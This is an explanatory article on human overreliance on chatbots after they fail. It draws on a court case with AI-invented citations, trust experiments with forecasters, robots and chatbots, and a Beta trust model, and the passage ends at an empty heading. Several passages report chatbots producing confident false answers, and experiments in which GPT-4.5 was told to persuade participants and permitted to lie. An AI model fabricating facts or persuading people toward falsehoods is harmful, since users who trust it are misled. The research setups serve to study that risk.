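# Why people keep relying on chatbots after the chatbots have failed them

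## What counts as relying on a chatbot after it has failed?

Chatbots are assistants that answer in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and companion apps. All of them sometimes give false answers. People often keep using them after finding this out, and some keep believing them, even when an earlier error has lost them money or work, or damaged their reputation.

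*Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (McCool, 2026), an Alabama Supreme Court opinion in a family dispute over two trusts, provides an unusually clear example. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed an opening brief citing cases that did not exist, and opposing counsel's brief named at least six of them. In a single footnote to the reply brief, the lawyer admitted only to misquoting two journal articles, blamed a first use of an AI research tool, and promised that "The mistake will not recur." In the same footnote, the lawyer cited two nonexistent cases, one of which opposing counsel had already flagged.

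The rest of the reply was no better. It cited one invented case, *Hughes v. Glover*, in at least five places, and a case it cited on trustees who enrich themselves was about public school funding. In April 2026 the court dismissed the appeal, ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 to the other side and double court costs, and referred the matter to the state bar. Justice Cook wrote in a concurrence that it was hard to imagine how this could have happened, "absent, perhaps, using AI to craft the apology for having used AI".

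### What the court records can show

The best-known public record of such cases is a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth.

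Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found no steady improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, more than some earlier models did. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so newer models could still account for the decline.

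Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. It leaves out fakes that nobody caught. It also leaves out filings in which someone used a chatbot and every citation was sound, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Courts are also unusually likely to catch invented material because their proceedings are public and lawyers face penalties for false claims, as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* points out, while journalists and programmers make similar mistakes with fewer people checking.

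The database also doesn't mainly record people who failed to learn. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found only five lawyers who appeared more than once. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, but even that may not be a relapse, because all four filings could have come before the first reprimand. People representing themselves accounted for another 160 cases, and they still made up most of the database in November 2026, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

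Counting lawyers whose names appear more than once can also miss persistence, because a lawyer can repeat the error within a single case, as the Alabama lawyer did. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, did the same. Charlotin records that when the court and opposing counsel challenged the invented cases they had cited, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

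### Why the errors are hard to spot

Researchers call a confident falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to the way developers train and grade the models. A model that cannot tell a true statement from a similar-looking false one will sometimes produce the false one, and the usual tests then reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests get models that guess. The people who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

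These failures are harder to live with because they don't come where people expect them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a common experience in which a model answers one prompt correctly, then gives a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same, and the user cannot see in advance where the weak spots lie. Intuition is a poor guide because a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a human's, as *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues. For instance, adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Alabama reply brief was similarly uneven. One citation led to a real case that supported the lawyer's point, although the quotation was not in it. Another, in the same format and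 the same assured tone, did not lead to any case.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a chatbot will give good answers or act well, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an answer or handing over a task. Someone with a deadline may rely on a chatbot without trusting it much, and someone who trusts it completely may still prefer to write their own letters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, noting that trust may lead to reliance but only reliance is directly observable.

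The Alabama opinion shows that the lawyer relied on the chatbot, but not whether the lawyer trusted it. The lawyer may have believed the citations or may never have thought about them. The court did not decide whether the lawyer included the fake citations intentionally, recklessly or negligently, because they wasted everyone's time in any case.

Overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong. To measure it, Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They then looked at how much of the false material reached the final work. Some of the people who overrelied most hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the error.

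Accepting an answer is only half of the picture, since a user can also go wrong by turning down a good one. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the user loses good help |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on a chatbot and how reliable it is for the task at hand. (Engineers also use the word for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a separate matter.) If a chatbot gets 7 of every 100 citations wrong, roughly the rate that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured for GPT-5.1, a lawyer who accepts all 100 will file 7 wrong citations, and one who rejects them all will lose 93 good ones.

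A third lawyer, knowing the error rate, might strike out seven citations at random. The share rejected would then equal the share that is wrong, which looks like perfect calibration, but on average between six and seven of the seven fakes would still go into the brief. A user can know how good a chatbot is overall without knowing which of its answers to reject. The lawyer can find the fake citations by looking them all up, while a user who asks for a clearer version of their own paragraph can judge the result by reading it.

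### Three kinds of persistence

Saying that someone "kept relying" on a chatbot after it failed can mean any of three things. Continued use means still consulting the chatbot, whether or not the person checks its answers. Continued unchecked acceptance means still acting on its answers without checking them. Continued emotional involvement means still feeling close to the chatbot or comforted by it, as a user of a companion app might. A person can feel this way while knowing that the chatbot gets facts wrong.

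Continued use, unchecked acceptance and overreliance each need their own evidence. Login records can establish continued use, but they cannot show whether users checked an answer before acting on it. Unchecked acceptance is a way of working that does no harm when the chatbot is right, and it becomes overreliance only when the chatbot is wrong.

In the Alabama case, the only mistake was accepting the AI's output without checking it. McCool blamed lawyers who fail to verify what AI tools give them, and said that AI-assisted research can be quite helpful to lawyers and judges. Justice Cook even suggested that a lawyer's failure to use AI might one day count as incompetence. Using AI is also ordinary practice, and Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work. The penalties fit this view, since the court did not forbid the lawyer to use AI. It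 required another lawyer in good standing to sign anything the lawyer files there in future, which in effect adds a second person who ought to check.

Using the same tool to draft the entire reply would have been harmless if the lawyer had then looked up every case. A single lookup would have been enough to remove the citation that opposing counsel had already flagged, which leads in the real law reports to a custody dispute between a mother and a child's grandparents. Checking may not always be worth the time for an ordinary user with an ordinary question, but a lawyer who signs a brief has to do it. Nothing in the opinion suggests emotional involvement.

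### Failures that people know about

A demonstrated failure is an error that the user has seen or heard about. Many errors go unnoticed, and someone who has accepted ten false answers without catching any has seen no reason to stop using the chatbot. Many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database were probably in this position when they filed. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. Such cases are good evidence of overreliance, but we can learn little from them about how people respond to failure, because the lawyers did not yet know about the errors.

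Knowing in general that chatbots make things up is a weaker warning than a demonstrated failure. Scientific American recounts that in May 2026 the author of a book on how AI is shaping public discourse acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed. The author presumably knew that chatbots do this, but a writer can know that without realizing that a particular quotation is fake.

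The Alabama case is useful because the lawyer replied after opposing counsel's brief had exposed failures that had gone unnoticed. The lawyer failed to take in a correction, repeating a citation that had specifically been shown to be false. The lawyer also added new fakes, apparently without having concluded from the old ones that new citations needed checking. A person could easily avoid the first lapse and still commit the second. Measuring how common either lapse is among chatbot users would take experiments with repeated errors, since courts see only the people who get caught.

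People may keep relying on a chatbot after a known failure for several reasons. They may seldom find out whether later answers are right, so that one known error gets lost among many apparent successes. They may have weighed the benefits against the errors and sensibly decided to carry on. Unpredictable success may keep them trying again, an effect called intermittent reinforcement. The time and effort they have already put in, a sunk cost, may make them reluctant to stop. Or they may have grown attached to the chatbot. More than one of these could be true of the same person, and an explanation of why someone keeps using a chatbot may not explain why they accept its answers without checking.

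## How did people respond to errors by earlier machines?

Before chatbots, researchers studied how people respond to mistakes by forecasting formulas, automated aids and robots. Two of their best-known findings seem to contradict each other. In one set of experiments, people gave up on a forecasting model after seeing it err, even though it forecast more accurately than they did. In another, people facing a smoke-filled hallway followed a robot that had led them to the wrong room a few minutes earlier.

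### Giving up on a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies with 2,367 participants.

In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's rank among classmates as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups practiced on 15 applicants and learned the true result each time. One of these saw only its own predictions, one saw only the model's, and one saw both. The fourth group, the control, skipped the practice. Everyone then faced ten more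 applicants and chose in advance whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the true rank.

The model wasn't especially good. In the group that saw both sets of practice predictions, it missed by 23 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by 27. Still, people in every group of every study would have done better on average by choosing the model, but those who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both sets of predictions, 83% of whom, across the five studies, had seen the model beat the human.

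The effect also appeared when participants predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, even though their error was nearly twice the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions instead of their own. But it was not always large. Among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, and chance could explain it in the other. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

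People judged the model more harshly than they judged themselves. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. One reason may be that participants in the later studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they could see a human error as one that practice would fix.

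People do not start out averse to algorithms. The control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Much of the contrary evidence they review concerns matters of taste, such as recommending jokes and films, or comes from experiments in which people had seen the algorithm err.

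*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports a similar fall from high initial trust. In three studies, students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. It seems to have made errors easier to excuse without helping the students tell a good aid from a bad one.

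### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot to a conference room in a real building, supposedly to fill in a survey. The robot guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and turned two circles before reaching the right one.

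Once the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs over it. All 26 followed the robot.

The researchers then tried worse robots on small groups of new volunteers. Some saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in.

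These results are a little less alarming than they sound. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, and its earlier failure had only caused a detour. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Some may have been playing along, and many may never have compared the robot's directions with the sign. The test with the dark room had only six participants.

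Three members of the same team, Robinette, Howard and Wagner, got a different result in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), which asked 106 people to find their way out of a virtual maze. Participants kept a $1 bonus if they escaped within 30 seconds, but it shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one took a long way round or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

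After bad guidance, reported trust in the robot fell by 53%, yet 42 of 60 people (70%) chose it again. After good guidance, 25 of 30 (83%) did, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 42 who chose the robot again after bad guidance, 20 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. Lee and See (2004) had already observed in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

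A second experiment replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency, in which the 129 participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Reported trust again fell by 53% after bad guidance, but this time only 31 of 60 people used the robot again, compared with 29 of 30 after good guidance. Many people kept using a robot they no longer trusted when a dollar was at stake, but they were less willing to do so when their simulated survival was at stake.

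### Deferring to a robot that answers at random

People in the maze could see that the robot had failed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people can't see that a robot has failed. They had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online take part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

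After participants gave an answer, a robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
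| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than a coin toss when the robot disagreed with them. Random advice can have this effect because, when people are right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts them is wrong about 65% of the time. Uncertainty made people more willing to switch. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had started out 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept it. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

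These experiments show overreliance, but they don't show people forgiving a failure, because nobody told the participants which answers were right. Someone whose robot disagreed half the time could have decided the robot was faulty or just as easily blamed their own memory.

### How trust changes with experience

A failure usually changes trust more than a success does. In the mazes, one round of bad guidance cut reported trust by 53%, while a round of good guidance changed it by 4% or less. Trust started high and had little room to rise, which explains part of the difference.

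The Beta model of trust, which Guo and Yang developed for people working with robots, captures this imbalance with two running totals. One total, *a*, stands for good experience with the machine and the other, *b*, for bad experience. Trust is then a number between 0 and 1:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The name comes from the beta distribution in statistics, whose mean has this form. The starting values represent what the person expected before using the machine. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed and typically larger amount to *b*. In the table, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. Two people start with trust of 0.80, one with a short history of using the machine and one with a history ten times as long.

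| | Short history: *a*, *b* | Trust | Long history: *a*, *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 8, 2 | 0.80 | 80, 20 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8, 5 | 0.62 | 80, 23 | 0.78 |
| After 6 successes | 14, 5 | 0.74 | 86, 23 | 0.79 |
| After 12 successes | 20, 5 | 0.80 | 92, 23 | 0.80 |

Because of the long history, a person who has used a machine happily for months may barely react to a failure that would greatly reduce a newcomer's trust. But the long history does not shorten the recovery, since both people need 12 successes to get back to 0.80. With these weights, the number of successes needed is three times the ratio of *a* to *b* before the failure, so someone whose trust stood at 0.95 would need 57.

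Weighting failures more heavily also makes people trust a machine less than its accuracy justifies. If a machine is right 90% of the time and the person sees every result, trust eventually settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. The person has to recognize the failures, though, because a false answer that passes for a true one counts as a success and adds to *a*.

Experiments suggest that the timing of an error matters. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a large early error by a forecasting algorithm reduced people's reliance on it substantially and persistently, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. The Beta model explains why an early error reduces trust more at first, since there are few earlier results to offset it. It does less well at explaining why the damage lasts, because it only keeps totals and so gives the same final level of trust whether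 an error comes early or late.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. They showed 364 people a series of 14 images that an AI system had classified. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The system made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake was serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

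Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. The average was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. The lowest average, 2.72, followed a serious mistake at the end, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake at the end. One participant said that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The significant differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting.

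These results may conflict less than they appear. Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, so no correct answers could restore it after a mistake on the last image. A late error may reduce trust most right after it happens, and the effect may then fade, which would fit both studies. The experiment also used only fourteen images, so an error that counts as late in it would come early for someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year.

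### Why people leave one machine and follow another

Feedback explains part of the difference between aversion and overtrust. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after every practice prediction, so the model's errors were easy to see. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes other experiments with this common design, in which people sort factory items with an automated aid and then learn which items were faulty. People in such studies trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Holbrook's participants got no such feedback and deferred to a robot whose advice was worthless. Chatbot users often lack this feedback too, because a chatbot's answer seldom comes with the correct one.

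Feedback cannot fully explain this, because people in the staged fire had seen the robot go wrong. Freel and colleagues also cite older research in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they rely on a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues found this almost by accident when they varied the payment rule in one study. Participants who were paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of the usual five, had more confidence in their own predictions than participants under the stricter rules. Their confidence in the model was about the same as the others', but they chose it less often. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, doubted what they had seen and thought the robot was better at the task.

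The kind of question can change this balance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, people who received ethical advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of them mentioned following it blindly. However, these self-reports are weaker evidence than the behavior of Holbrook's participants. The kind of question probably matters a lot with chatbots too, because people often ask them about things they do not know. People who know less about a subject are less able to spot errors and have more reason to defer.

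People do not respond consistently to high stakes. In the mazes, more people abandoned the failed robot when the task became a matter of survival, and in Freel's experiment a serious late error reduced trust in the system more in the military setting. Yet everyone followed the robot in the staged fire, where the danger should have felt more real.

Georgia Tech reports that the researchers suggested time pressure may have turned the robot into an authority figure. Time pressure alone can't account for the result, because people in the on-screen maze also had a countdown clock during the simulated emergency, and about half of them still chose to go without the robot. A more likely explanation is that people in the maze had to decide before each round whether they wanted the robot, and had read that about half of people survived without one. In the hallway, nobody asked people to choose, and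 the robot was already pointing the way. Chatbot users also face deadlines, and their situation is a little like the hallway, because an answer is already on the screen and nothing prompts them to consider doing without it.

The most important difference for chatbots may be how much work it takes to do without them. Dietvorst's participants had to make their own prediction for every applicant, even if they had chosen to bet on the model, so rejecting the model took no extra work. A person who rejects a chatbot's draft has to write one, and a programmer who rejects its code has to find another way to solve the problem. Even someone as averse to errors as Dietvorst's participants might therefore keep using a chatbot to avoid that work, whether or not they still trust its answers.

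The older experiments also gave people few ways to use a machine cautiously. Someone who bet on Dietvorst's model had to accept all ten of its predictions, and someone who followed the robot through the maze could not look up the exit on a map, so continuing to use the machine mostly meant accepting its output unchecked. Some evidence suggests that people respond differently when they have more freedom. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error stopped mattering once users had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. Chatbot users usually have even more control than that.

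## What do people do when a chatbot is repeatedly wrong?

The machines in the older experiments gave a number, a direction or a short verdict. A chatbot can also explain its answer and respond to objections, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or easier to excuse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how repeated errors change people's reliance on a chatbot. People came to rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong if they learned the right answers, but those who didn't learn them relied on it about as much as other participants relied on a chatbot that was always right.

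### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong or feel unsure about. For example, if sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, was the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? (The answer is day 9.) Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In the first experiment, they got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

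Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor" in a messaging window. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. For each conversation the researchers gave it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Participants did not know this, although the instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct. They could talk for up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they took little more than a minute on average. Then they answered the question again.

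The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Each participant was randomly assigned an advisor that defended the right answer in all four, two or none of them. The conversations covered questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An advisor that was always right therefore confirmed the two correct answers and corrected the two mistakes, while one that was always wrong disputed the correct answers and endorsed the mistakes.

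In the fifth conversation, which served as the test, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer, regardless of the advisor's record. The persuasion rate is the share of participants who switched to the advisor's side.

### With and without the right answers

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students went through the same procedure without this feedback. The fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the advisor was right about it roughly half the time.

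| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Persuasion rate with feedback | Persuasion rate without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Some people would have changed their answer on a second attempt even if nobody had tried to persuade them. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues assumed that a person with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time, and a person with complete confidence would never switch. For a confidence of *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

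expected switching by chance = (1 − *c*) / 2

Average confidence on the final question in the first experiment was 21%, which gives (1 − 0.21) / 2, or about 40%. The 61% for the always-wrong advisor was significantly higher. People who had just learned that this advisor was wrong all four times still leaned towards its answer, though much less than people whose advisor had always been right.

The feedback did have an effect. When participants disagreed with the always-wrong advisor, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. The rise to 61% in the fifth doesn't mean people had forgiven the advisor, because they had little idea about the fifth question after being confident about the fourth.

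Participants judged the always-wrong advisor more harshly than their behavior suggested. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, and they recognized that it had often been wrong. Similarly, some people in the virtual maze chose a robot again even though they no longer trusted it. People who would otherwise have to guess may still find a discredited advisor's argument useful.

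Nobody told the participants without feedback that the advisor had failed, but Jones and colleagues had expected them to notice anyway, for instance when the advisor contradicted itself or said something they knew to be false. To some extent they did, since they thought the always-right advisor had made fewer errors than the other two. In the first conversation, an advisor that disagreed with them persuaded 88% when it defended the truth and only 54% when it defended a falsehood.

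But rejecting one false answer didn't make them more wary of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, merely suspecting an error may do little to protect users from later ones. The experiment without feedback is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a demonstrated failure. It is better evidence that people can encounter repeated failures without treating them as a reason to rely on the chatbot less.

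### When people are sure of the right answer

People may have switched because they barely believed their original answers. For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore chose as the final question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was overrelying on it.

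The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, which ruled out the possibility that the first two experiments had differed only because they took place at different times. About half the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a hint that named one option as correct without giving a reason.

| | Persuasion rate after an always-right record | Persuasion rate after an always-wrong record |
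|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The advisor's record mattered a great deal with feedback, but again made no significant difference without it. Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor did slightly better in conversation than the always-right one, but chance could explain that.

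By chance alone, about 2.8% of such confident people should have switched. The 21% who gave in to the always-wrong advisor after feedback was not significantly above this baseline, and neither was the 6% for hints. Feedback can therefore come close to ending reliance when people are sure of their answers. This does not establish that feedback ended reliance in the conversations, because each conversation group had only about 50 people, and a fifth of the group given feedback still gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain of.

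The 67% result shows a different risk. These people had correctly learned that their advisor was reliable, and two-thirds of them followed it when it finally made a mistake.

Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, compared with 17% for hints, so persuasion rates depend on the quality of the argument as well as trust in the advisor. Still, feedback about the advisor's record had a similar effect on both. Participants seem to have learned simply whether the source was usually right or usually wrong, which didn't require a conversation.

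### Why trust seems to start high

In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the advisor persuaded about 90% of the people who got no feedback on its accuracy in the final conversation, however accurate it had been. Persuasion did not rise or fall systematically over the course of the conversations. The researchers had expected people to be cautious with an unfamiliar advisor and to defer to it only once it had proved accurate, but these people deferred without any such proof. The researchers concluded that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it when they see evidence of errors.

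Their fourth experiment supports this and also compares chatbots with people. 263 American adults, recruited online, received advice either from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, or from another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor was right in either two or all four of the first four conversations. Across all conversations, including those in which people agreed with the advisor from the start, their final answer matched the model's 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

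The model was more persuasive than human advisors before it had any track record. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, it persuaded 83% of people, compared with 50% for human advisors. By the end, a model that had always been right persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase.

A better record made only the model more persuasive. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

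One likely reason is that the human advisors often could not explain the answers they had to defend. Even when their assigned answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One advisor, discussing a balloon in an accelerating car, claimed that helium makes the balloon "defy gravity". Feedback might have shown that such an advisor's answer was right, but the explanation gave people little reason to listen next time. People may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to its future performance.

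People penalized the model's errors more than a human's, which resembles algorithm aversion, but they didn't abandon the model. After being wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had always been right.

Trust in a chatbot can rise as well as fall, but when persuasion starts near 90%, a good record has little room to raise it. The third experiment left more room, since the two conversation groups averaged 43% without feedback. With feedback, the always-right record raised persuasion about 24 points above that average, and the always-wrong record lowered it by about 22. The fourth experiment also offers tentative evidence of a rise. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which the model's starting record did not guarantee that it was defending the truth, persuasion rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record. They had not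 planned this analysis, and a variant of it gave a weaker result.

People can also be persuaded by a chatbot at the start without trusting it highly. In the third experiment's first round with feedback, hints that gave an answer without an explanation persuaded only about 30% of the people who disagreed with them, while conversations persuaded 61% to 74%. Much of the chatbot's early success must therefore have come from what it said in the conversations.

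### When people can choose whether to ask

Participants in these experiments had to hold all five conversations, so the results show whether people kept accepting the advisor's answers, but not whether they would have kept using it. Two other groups of researchers let participants choose whether to keep using an advisor.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The sourdough question tempts people in the same way, because dividing ten days by two is easier than reasoning backwards from a full jar. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

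In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, which had 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers call this uncritical adoption of a machine's answer "cognitive surrender".

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. It leaves out the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot, and some of the people who gave its wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone accepted it without thinking, since they may have considered the explanation and found it convincing. The share of puzzles people solved is a better measure of the harm. People with no chatbot solved 45.8%, while people with one solved 71.0% when its answer was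 right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among those whose chatbot was wrong more often, though again, nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

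They did this without becoming suspicious of everything, accepting 92.2% of the chatbot's correct answers, slightly more than the 87.6% in the other group. Because the chatbot was right or wrong at random, they could not use its record to decide which answers to reject and had to judge each one on its merits. They seem to have thought harder in general. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64.2% of them were right, compared with 42.4% of the others.

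This is more useful than a general loss of trust because people get better at telling good answers from bad ones. However, the same people still followed about 58% of the faulty answers. Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a chatbot's unscripted errors. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could answer, guess or say that they didn't know.

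One of these experiments had 812 participants, some of whom could ask the model about any of six questions. Those with nothing at stake asked it about 5.4 of the six on average, even though nearly everything it told them was false. They declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 17% for people without the model. They also got fewer answers right (10% versus 28%) but were more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 versus 30.

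Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They consulted the model slightly less often, on about 4.9 of the six questions, and got 17% right. The small stakes made people somewhat more careful, but most still consulted the model on most questions. In a later experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, like the summary at the top of a search page, and again very few people said they didn't know.

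Marcoccia and colleagues gave no feedback during the task, so participants didn't find out that they were repeatedly being misled. The results show that people can keep consulting a chatbot that is wrong nearly every time, at least for a few minutes, but not how they respond to errors they know about.

### What users report about their own trust

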